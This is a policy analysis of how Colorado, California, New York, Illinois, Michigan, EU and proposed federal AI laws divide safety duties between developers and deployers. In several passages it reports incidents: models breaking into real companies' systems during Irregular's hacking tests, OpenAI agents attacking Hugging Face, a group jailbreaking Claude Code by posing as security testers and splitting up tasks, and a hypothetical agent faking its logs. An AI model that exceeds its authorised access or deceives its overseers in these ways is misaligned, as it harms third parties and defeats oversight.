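Colorado's new AI law drops the old law's duty of care and impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The old law also required developers to disclose known discrimination risks to the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, but the new law does not.

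Not all of the changes favoured companies. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and deployers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. It suggests that the liability rules may lead companies to keep doing the assessments the statute no longer requires. A company that expects to defend its part in a decision has a reason to document it.

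### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) on the "provider", usually the original developer. Anyone who later modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models).

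Under the European Commission's guidelines, a change counts as significant if the modifier uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields.

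Here is what those thresholds mean for someone who modifies a model, at the earlier price of $139 million for 10^26 operations:

| What the modifier knows | Threshold in operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 4 × 10^25 | $56 million |
| The original has systemic risk, but its computing is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| The original has no systemic risk, and its computing is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |

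For a very large model, the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider is one-twelfth as high if the modifier does not know how much computing went into the model. A developer that keeps that amount secret therefore makes it easier for downstream modifiers to become providers by accident.

The start-up's 10^22 operations are below all three thresholds. It might still count as a provider, because stripping out refusals could significantly change a model's systemic risk with hardly any computing. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion", which allows for that argument. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original computing. On that reading, a company that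 uses that much computing to improve a model's Portuguese becomes a provider, but one that uses very little to make it willing to help with a weapon does not.

If a modifier crosses the threshold, its documentation, summary of training data and copyright policy need to cover only its own changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

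### Michigan's proposed felonies

On the day she introduced HB 4668, Representative Lightner also introduced a bill aimed at people who misuse AI. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025) would create three felonies:

- possessing, developing, deploying or modifying an AI system with the intent to use it to commit another crime, with a sentence of eight years;
- developing, deploying or modifying an AI system and using it to further a crime or an attempted one, also with eight years;
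- designing, distributing, cataloguing or storing AI systems for another person, with the intent that the person use them to commit a crime, with four years.

Judges could not suspend these sentences, and offenders would serve them in addition to the sentence for the underlying crime. Someone who received five years for fraud could serve thirteen if he had modified a model to carry it out. According to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, Lightner said the bill treats AI as "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty".

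The bill would change little for most deployers because its offences depend on intent. The security firm commits no crime when its client has agreed to the test, so it has no criminal intent. Security testers would have to rely on this argument because the bill exempts only police officers. The start-up would be guilty if it sold its assistant intending that customers use it for crimes, but a prosecutor would have a much harder case if it only suspected that some of them would. A deployer that connected an agent to a power grid with no permissions or monitoring would be reckless, but it would not have committed any of these three offences.

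HB 4667 also doesn't define "deploy", although its companion bill does. A person who asks a public chatbot to write a scam letter has not developed or modified an AI system, and it is debatable whether he has possessed or deployed one. FOX 47 News' *Michigan lawmakers propose felony charges for AI-assisted crimes* reported that some legislators had concerns about the bill's clarity. The bill's definition of "person" includes corporations, but it provides only for prison and restitution, so a corporation could face only restitution.

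### Duties that arrive by contract

Deployers can feel the effects of frontier laws that don't apply to them. A large developer has to follow its own safety protocol, and some of the promises in it depend on what customers do. Suppose the protocol says that only vetted security companies may use a model with its hacking filters relaxed. To keep that promise with the security firm, the developer would need to:

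1. check who owns the firm and what work it does;
2. sign a contract that limits the firm to systems it has permission to test;
3. relax the filters on the firm's account and leave them on for everyone else;
4. monitor the account, and suspend it if the firm breaks the contract.

If the firm lends its login to an unvetted partner, it breaches its contract but does not violate SB 53. The developer could cut off the firm's access and sue. If the developer promised in its protocol to suspend access for such misuse, but notices it and does nothing, California's Attorney General could seek a fine against the developer. The law therefore gives the developer a reason to supervise its customer, while the state never deals with the customer.

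These contracts may reach well beyond the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models across the country. A security firm in Ohio would probably get the same contract as one in Chicago.

How much a contract achieves depends on the developer, because the laws don't require developers to restrict how customers use a model. A developer that wants more customers could write permissive terms, and the Attorney General would have nothing to enforce if the developer's protocol were lenient.

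A developer can also use its terms to protect itself, for example by requiring the security firm to pay for any claim that arises from the firm's use of the agent. Colorado forbids such transfers for discrimination claims, but Michigan's HB 4668 has no comparable rule for critical risks. New York's act, as published by the State Senate, expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe. A court might well agree that the security firm was at fault for failing to block the supplier's server, but the firm would not have broken any duty in the act.

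With open weights, the developer has much less leverage. It can publish a licence that forbids removing safeguards, but the start-up can ignore it. The developer has no account to suspend and can't see the start-up's servers, so it may not discover the breach until the product is on sale. Even if it wins a lawsuit, people who have downloaded the model without safeguards will still have it.

### Outside evaluators and the Irregular tests

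The state laws barely mention outside evaluators, who also handle frontier models when testing them for dangerous abilities. The three enacted laws require large developers to disclose how far evaluators were involved, but impose no safety duties on the evaluators themselves. Illinois's rules on competence and financial interests apply to auditors but not to evaluators, even though evaluators may run a model capable of hacking.

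An evaluator controls many of the same things as a deployer. It builds the test environment, chooses the tools and decides what the model can access. It may also work with fewer safeguards than any customer would have, because a developer may switch off the filters to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, as OpenAI did for its own tests before the Hugging Face attack.

In May 2026, Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm, tested Google's Gemini on a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model had to retrieve information from fictional companies' software. Gemini was not supposed to have internet access, but the test environment allowed it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of the fictional companies had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two cases,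 it searched the web, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them to enter those companies' systems.

Google says the model treated the websites as part of the test and stopped in all three cases without causing harm. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular's tests, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta said its model did not escape from a secure environment or carry out an advanced cyberattack. Unlike Gemini, Anthropic's model continued after it identified that it was in real companies' systems.

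Like the security firm in the earlier example, Irregular controlled the safeguard that would have been most dependable, a rule blocking the test machines from the internet. That rule would have kept Gemini out of all three companies, however it behaved. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side.

The definition of "deploy" affects how much a developer must disclose about such a test. The three enacted laws don't count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment, so Google could give Irregular an unreleased frontier model to test without publishing a transparency report, even after the model had broken into somebody's server. The confidential summaries for the state might also omit the test, because another company carries it out and it may not count as "internal use."

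Michigan's wording might produce a different result. Its definition of deployment exempts the use of a model only "as reasonably necessary" for development or evaluation. The Attorney General could argue that a hacking test on the open internet went beyond what was necessary and therefore counted as deployment. The developer would answer that the test was necessary and only the internet connection was a mistake. If the state won, the developer might have to justify the deployment in its next transparency report.

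A developer must report a critical safety incident whether or not it has deployed the model, so the evaluation exclusion doesn't remove that duty. But nothing in Google's account fits the enacted laws' definition of such an incident, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that Gemini deceived Google. SB 1047 had a broader definition, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Irregular had asked Gemini to break into fictional companies, not real ones, so the dispute would have been over whether the incident increased that risk.

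Reports could also arrive late because evaluators have no duty to make them. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, about two months after the Gemini test, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Illinois's 72-hour deadline depends on what the developer knows, not what the evaluator knows. If a similar test had injured someone, and the developer had first heard of it from the evaluator two months later, both companies could have complied with the act without reporting the injury to the state during those two months.

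SB 53's whistleblower rules, which leave out contractors, would probably not protect an evaluator's employee who wanted to warn the state sooner. Michigan's wider definition of an employee may cover a researcher at a testing firm.

Google notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew. It saw no need to tell the public because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. It confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

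## Should deployers carry frontier safety duties?

State Senator Scott Wiener's bills, and the laws that followed them, place frontier safety duties on developers. Some critics think the firms that use the models should share those duties. Others would drop the duties on developers and target harmful uses instead. They disagree mainly about who can prevent a disaster and how many companies a law should burden.

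### Why the laws stop at developers

To find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, a tester needs the model without its filters, a lot of computing power and experts who can recognise a dangerous answer. A pharmacy chain that deploys the model has none of these, and a developer would be unwise to give it the unfiltered version. Even if the chain could run the test, thousands of other deployers would be repeating it on the same model and getting the same result.

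Some of the danger also arises before any deployer has the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that any dangerous properties a model develops will probably emerge during training. A developer also has to protect its secret algorithms and guard against insiders who sabotage its safety systems, even if it has no customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so duties on outside deployers would not have applied.

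Extending these duties to deployers would also raise the total cost of compliance, because there are far more deployers than frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States. Suppose a safety protocol and its testing cost each company $1 million a year. Ten developers would pay $10 million in total, while 20,000 deployers would pay $20 billion, mostly to describe risks they can't measure. These figures are invented, but the ratio would be large on almost any assumptions. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can also slow AI development, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI.

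*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That reasoning suits developers better than deployers. A state learns something from each of ten developers' protocols, but after thousands of deployers had described their website assistants, it would learn very little from one more description.

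The claim that only developers can test is weaker than it looks, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves provide some of the best evidence against it. They want the law to cover companies based on their AI spending, rather than models based on their training computation. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which appeared shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model does better on many tasks when it is given more computing power to "think" after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. They also point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on its "scaffolding", the software and tools around the model.

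Deployers can extend what a model is able to do by building scaffolding, the software that connects it to tools, and by paying for more thinking time. Suppose a developer allows its model $20 of computing per attempt in a hacking test, and a security firm later connects the same model to specialised tools and spends $2,000 per attempt. The firm may discover an ability that the developer's test missed. The developer could have run the more expensive test, but it can't try every set of tools that its customers will invent.

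Ball and Ramakrishnan say only that frontier regulation should put less emphasis on models and uses. They accept that harmful uses may need new laws, and they don't claim that only developers should have duties. Their argument therefore supports giving developers the heaviest duties, but it doesn't show that deployers should have none.

### The case for sharing the duties

Few writers have argued that frontier safety laws in particular should impose duties on deployers. Howell (2026) comes close in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* She argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone.

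The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says that California's and New York's bills focus on large developers, overlook smaller ones, and fail to recognise that downstream deployers can make a model less safe by modifying it. But CCIA joined a coalition letter against the California bill and requested a veto in New York; it was not asking for duties on deployers. A group can believe that a law covers too few people and still prefer no law, so the complaint is best judged separately from the lobbying.

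The complaint that these laws leave out deployers is a good one for open models, because whoever modifies the model takes over nearly every safeguard. It is weaker for rented models, because the developer keeps its filters and monitoring in place.

The argument from permissions also applies to rented models, because the deployer decides what its agent can access. A developer can require its customers to set sensible limits, but the customers still have to set them. If a firm connects an agent to a power station and leaves it unsupervised overnight, a better protocol at the developer would probably not help much.

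Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to developer-only laws for another reason. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but consider them wholly incomplete as a response to the market and social problems those companies exploit. They want an expert federal agency to cover safety testing, competition and data protection. Most of that is unrelated to catastrophic risk, so their argument adds little to the case for requiring deployers to have a safety protocol.

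### Who noticed the attacks

Supporters of deployer duties also say that the firm using a model will see an incident first. The record so far is mixed.

In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a cyber-espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The group got the model to help by claiming to work for a legitimate security company and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

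Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days working out the campaign's scale, closed accounts as it identified them, and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. These details come from Anthropic itself, but the case is the clearest example of a developer detecting and stopping misuse that nobody else had reported to it.

GTG-1002 built its own software around Claude Code, which arguably made the group a deployer, but it would not have filed an incident report. A duty on deployers does not stop those who mean harm. The remaining safeguard in such a case is the developer's ability to see activity across all its accounts. The developer would not have had that ability if the group had used a downloaded model.

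The case provides much less evidence about honest deployers, because there was no honest company between Anthropic and the attackers. In two of the 2026 incidents, developers learned what had happened from other companies. Hugging Face reported one, according to California's complaint, and Irregular reported the other about two months after its Gemini test. If Irregular had been required to tell developers within three days, they could have looked for the same behaviour in their other tests that spring.

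Developers have the best chance of spotting a malicious customer, but an honest deployer or evaluator may be the first to know that an agent has accessed a system it shouldn't have. A reporting duty would help with incidents at honest firms, but not against malicious customers.

### Regulating use instead of development

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) makes the fullest case against regulating developers. Perault wrote it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. He argues that if someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. Similarly, legislators did not burden the protocols behind websites and email, but people who used them to break the law were still liable. Most harmful conduct is already illegal with or without AI, so Perault would fund enforcement, such as technical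 training for prosecutors, before passing new laws. The IEEE Spectrum essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* takes the same side.

The hammer comparison works for fraud, where prosecutors can find the fraudster, courts can order repayment, and other fraudsters then have some reason to hesitate. It works much less well for an attack that kills 50 people. Punishment comes too late for the victims, and the attacker may be dead, or may be abroad, as GTG-1002's operators presumably were. The Hugging Face attack may have had no human attacker to punish, because nobody appears to have told the agents to break into that company. Drugs, cars and aircraft are also precedents. American law regulates how companies make them, because waiting for injuries would be a poor way to discover a defect.

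Perault also argues that rules on development hurt start-ups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance. IBM and Meta likewise told New York legislators that the RAISE Act would place unworkable burdens on small developers, according to PYMNTS. Assemblymember Alex Bores replied that it would apply only to the largest companies, those spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. His description largely fits the enacted laws, which place only the lighter duties on start-ups below the revenue threshold.

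Start-ups could do worse under rules on use, since far more of them deploy models than train frontier ones. Perault uses "regulate use" to mean enforcing the general law against people who cause harm, but a legislature might instead require every deployer to write a risk assessment, as Colorado's abandoned 2024 act did for certain systems. Perault's version is cheap for start-ups but does little to prevent a disaster. Requiring risk assessments might do more to prevent one, but would burden many of the small firms he wants to protect.

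CCIA also objected that New York's bill required developers to prepare for risks from third parties' use of their models. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a developer that must prepare for misuse is answerable for its own preparations, much as a carmaker must design a fuel tank for crashes that other drivers cause. It would be unfair to blame a developer for every crime a customer commits, and New York's replacement act expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

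Newsom made part of the case for regulating use in his message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them. But he also wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which again puts the duties on developers of large models and does not address where customers use them. He had apparently objected more to how strict SB 1047 was than to whom it covered.

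In Michigan, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, opposes HB 4668 and the companion bill on AI crimes, HB 4667. It makes four objections:

- **The bills punish conduct that is already illegal.** This is a reasonable criticism of HB 4667, which adds prison time for crimes that already exist. No general law requires a developer to test whether its model can help make a weapon, so the objection doesn't fit HB 4668.
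- **The definition of AI is so broad that it includes sorting a spreadsheet.** That definition is in HB 4667. HB 4668 applies to foundation models made by companies that have spent $100 million on computing in a year.
- **Lawyers will bring class actions over HB 4668's requirements even when nobody has been harmed.** The bill gives the power to seek its fines to the Attorney General. Employees could sue over retaliation, but the bill offers no obvious basis for a class action about missing paperwork.
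- **Developers will leave the state, probably for China or elsewhere in Asia.** A developer would gain little by moving if the law followed its product, as New York's does.

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Mackinac Center, calls HB 4668 well-intentioned but impractical and would prefer a single federal law. This objection is more serious, because Michigan's 90-day reports and audit rules differ from every other state's, and a developer would have to satisfy each state's rules.

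### What state bills already regulate

States would have less need to add deployers to frontier laws if they already had many rules on the use of AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills, found that roughly three-quarters focus on what people and organisations do with AI rather than on how developers design or build it. The bills' subjects include fraud, impersonation, election manipulation and discrimination, none of which is usually a catastrophic risk.

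The centre cautions that a bill may look like a rule on use while forcing developers to redesign their models. For example, a fraud law might make the developer jointly liable for whatever a customer does. The customer's conduct would trigger the law, but the developer would have to change its model in every state to protect itself. A law on developers can also burden deployers. If it required developers to supervise their customers, deployers would have a good deal of new paperwork even though the law placed no duties on them.

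Counting bills also exaggerates how much law there is. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies count of 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, or 12%, regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. Most of the rest have other purposes, such as funding research or setting up task forces. Together, the counts of bills and enacted laws suggest that states consider many bills about AI use but have so far imposed few duties on the companies using it, and hardly any that concern mass-casualty harm.

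### Four ways to cover deployers

A state could address deployers without copying the developer's duties. It could require deployers to report incidents, regulate only those that substantially modify a model, tie duties to what a model can access, or leave the matter to negligence law. The table applies each option to three familiar examples.

| | Pharmacy chain's website assistant | Security firm's rented agent | Start-up that removes refusals |
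|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Almost never has anything to report | Reports the login to the supplier's server | Reports serious misuse if it finds out |
| Duties for substantial modifiers | None | None | Tests the altered model before offering it |
| Duties scaled to autonomy and access | None | Access limits, logs and a person who can stop the agent | None, unless it connects the assistant to dangerous tools |
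| Negligence law | Liable if its carelessness injures someone | Same | Same |

Incident reporting is the cheapest duty to add. If 1% of 20,000 deployers had something to report each year, and each report took ten hours at $100 an hour, reporting would cost $200,000 a year in total. Detecting incidents would cost deployers more than that, but a firm that runs an autonomous agent should be monitoring it anyway.

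The simplest design would require the deployer to report an incident to the developer within a set time, such as 72 hours. In Illinois, the developer's own deadline for reporting to the state could run from when it receives that report. The developer could also compare reports from different customers. One odd login may be a customer's mistake, but twelve customers reporting the same behaviour in a week would suggest that the model is the cause. A deployer running a downloaded model would have to notify the state instead, because the developer may be unable to act on the information.

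Copying the existing definition of a critical safety incident would make the duty nearly useless. Every item in the definition requires actual harm except the one on deception, which covers only a model that deceives its *developer*. If the security firm's agent faked its activity log to hide a login from the firm, it would have deceived only a deployer, so the provision, read literally, wouldn't apply. A state would need to replace "developer" with "developer or deployer" and cover unauthorised access to other people's systems even if nobody was hurt.

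**Duties for substantial modifiers.** A duty on companies that substantially modify frontier models would answer CCIA's complaint and affect few firms, provided the state chose the right test for who is covered. The European test, based on the amount of computing power used, may miss a company that removes a model's refusals, because doing so takes very little. A state could instead cover anyone who knowingly removes or weakens a frontier model's safeguards and offers the result to others. They would have to test what the modified model will now do and publish a summary.

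The rule would be hard to enforce against the most dangerous modifiers because they are anonymous. Someone who uploads an altered model under a false name will not publish a test summary. The rule would still reach start-ups that operate openly, and it would give hosting sites a reason to ask about the altered models they host. It would also need an exception for researchers who remove safeguards to study them. Small firms would find the test itself hard, for the same reasons that favoured placing the duties on developers. A developer that publishes weights could reduce this problem by testing a version with its refusals removed before release and publishing the results for start-ups to build on.

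**Duties scaled to autonomy and access.** The danger from a rented model depends largely on what it can do without human approval. Autonomy alone is not enough to justify a duty, since an agent that orders office paper without approval is harmless. A sensible rule would apply only when an agent acts without a person approving each step and can reach something dangerous, such as laboratory equipment, a power grid or other people's computers.

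A deployer can at least tell whether such a rule applies to it, because any firm can list the systems it has connected an agent to. The duties could be modest: limiting the agent to approved systems, keeping logs the agent can't alter, and naming someone who can switch it off.

People would argue over the list of dangerous systems, and it would need regular updating. Many of the systems belong to utilities, banks and hospitals, which already have regulators, so Howell's point about managing risk in the industries that use AI is strongest here. A banking regulator knows far more about payment systems than a state office that receives frontier incident reports. The firms without an industry regulator would be those that work across industries, like the security firm, and a state might reasonably begin with them.

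**Negligence law** already requires the security firm to take reasonable care, so this option needs no new statute. If the firm's agent shuts down a hospital supplier, the supplier can sue. Nobody has to define autonomy or draw up a list, and careful firms don't have to fill in forms.

Liability deters best when the defendant can pay. If a start-up with $3 million in assets and insurance contributed to $1 billion of damage, it could cover only 0.3% of the loss. Negligence law also requires an injury and someone to sue, and it is hard to say in advance what reasonable care means for an agent that companies have used for only six months. States could help by requiring developers to warn deployers about dangerous behaviour they know of, as Colorado does for tools that make decisions about people. A deployer that ignored a written warning would struggle to claim that the accident was unforeseeable.

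On balance, the case for requiring deployers to have a full safety protocol or yearly audit is weak. Either would be expensive and would mostly produce documents about risks that the developer understands better. The case for requiring incident reports is much stronger, because they are cheap and may contain information that exists nowhere else. A narrow duty on commercial modifiers that remove safeguards also seems worthwhile, though it would reach only those who don't hide what they do. Rules on access are promising, but existing industry regulators should probably handle them first. Negligence law can handle ordinary accidents.

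### How federal bills would divide the work

Congress may settle part of this question by dividing AI regulation between the federal government and the states. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would keep their general laws and their authority over anything that happens at or after a model's deployment.

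The usual reason for this division is that training can't vary by state. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation compares AI with pig farming. Farmers can build different pens to satisfy Californians, but training a second frontier model for one state could cost a billion dollars. But a deployer can easily switch off a feature in Ohio and leave it on in Texas. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes a similar distinction between Congress, which governs the national market, and states, which police harmful uses within their borders.

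The training argument is sound but doesn't fit the state frontier laws very well. None of the three enacted laws requires a particular way of training a model. They require documents, and one protocol can satisfy several states. Meeting slightly different deadlines and audit requirements is a real burden, but it is closer to paperwork than to training several models.

The draft's line between development and deployment is also less clear than it sounds. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, which could count as a rule about development or about something that occurs "at" deployment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters, so the sponsors meant to override them. A court would still have to decide whether the draft's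 wording does that.

Opponents disliked the line for other reasons. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation both objected to restricting states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a December panel where Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who sponsored a frontier safety bill, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he also said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

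The sponsors introduced the draft as several bills. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and referral to committee on 23 July, with no later action.

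### What the FRONTIER Act would mean for deployers

The FRONTIER Act has tougher rules for developers than any state. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety protocol and a yearly audit. The largest would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were good enough, which no state audit covers. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the Act takes AI spending into account, but a company must still have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to enter the lowest tier.

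Saxena reported that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest requirements, but according to the sponsors' summary they would have none. The incident definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be much more useful than California's because it covers loss of control and theft of model weights even if nobody is injured, but only developers would have to report incidents.

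A deployer could become subject to the bill through an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and could limit the order to particular users or purposes. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. If the Secretary barred the use of a model for hacking, and the security firm knowingly carried on with the developer's help, the firm could owe up to $10 million a day. The order would be harder to apply to the start-up with downloaded weights. It would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but a start-up that had never dealt with the developer could argue that it wasn't acting in concert with anyone.

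The July bill restricts state law more narrowly than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules on deployers and users. The sponsors' summary mentions no three-year limit, so Fiefia's complaint seems to fit the June draft better.

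| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol for developers | Barred for three years | Barred |
| Incident reports by the security firm | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limits on what its agent can reach | Allowed | Allowed |
| Published tests by the start-up | Unclear | Unclear |
| Negligence claims | Allowed | Allowed |

The bill's main list of definitions includes "frontier developer" but not "developer" alone, so it is unclear whether the start-up, which both modifies a model and puts it to use, counts as a developer or a deployer. If a court called it a developer, a state could not make it publish its test results, and the federal act might not require it to either. The state would be free to act only if the court called it a deployer. Congress could avoid the problem by saying that a company with no federal duties is not a "developer" for the purpose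 of overriding state law.

The clause could also have two unintended effects. According to the summary, it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but all three would already be law when the bill passed, so their supporters could argue that their obligations are not "new". A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, also arguably falls outside the clause's three areas, so the bill might override the milder state laws while leaving room for a much stricter one.

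### Federal pressure on state laws in late 2026

The Trump administration is challenging state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement saying that federal rules override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over that act, and that Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. EPIC, the privacy group in the title, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state law.

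This pressure does not match the division Congress has been drawing between federal and state authority. Much of Colorado's old act covered the use of AI, which the June draft would have left to the states. The executive branch has also intervened in the release of models. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

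Preemption has failed in Congress before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Wiener told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the idea was like "a Night of the Living Dead" because it kept coming back.

The next version of the FRONTIER Act may look very different. Trahan released a new summary on 19 November that proposes "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under a floor, Illinois could presumably keep its shorter reporting deadline if the federal one were longer, and a state could add duties for modifiers without anyone first deciding whether a start-up was a developer. Companies would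 lose much of the uniformity they want. Somebody would also have to decide whether a law stricter on audits but weaker on incident reports counts as "more protective".

H.R. 9925 will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive a presidential veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A federal law in 2027 therefore probably requires a compromise between Democrats, who want strong state laws to survive,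 and the president, who wants to eliminate them. Until they reach one, states can still decide which duties deployers have.
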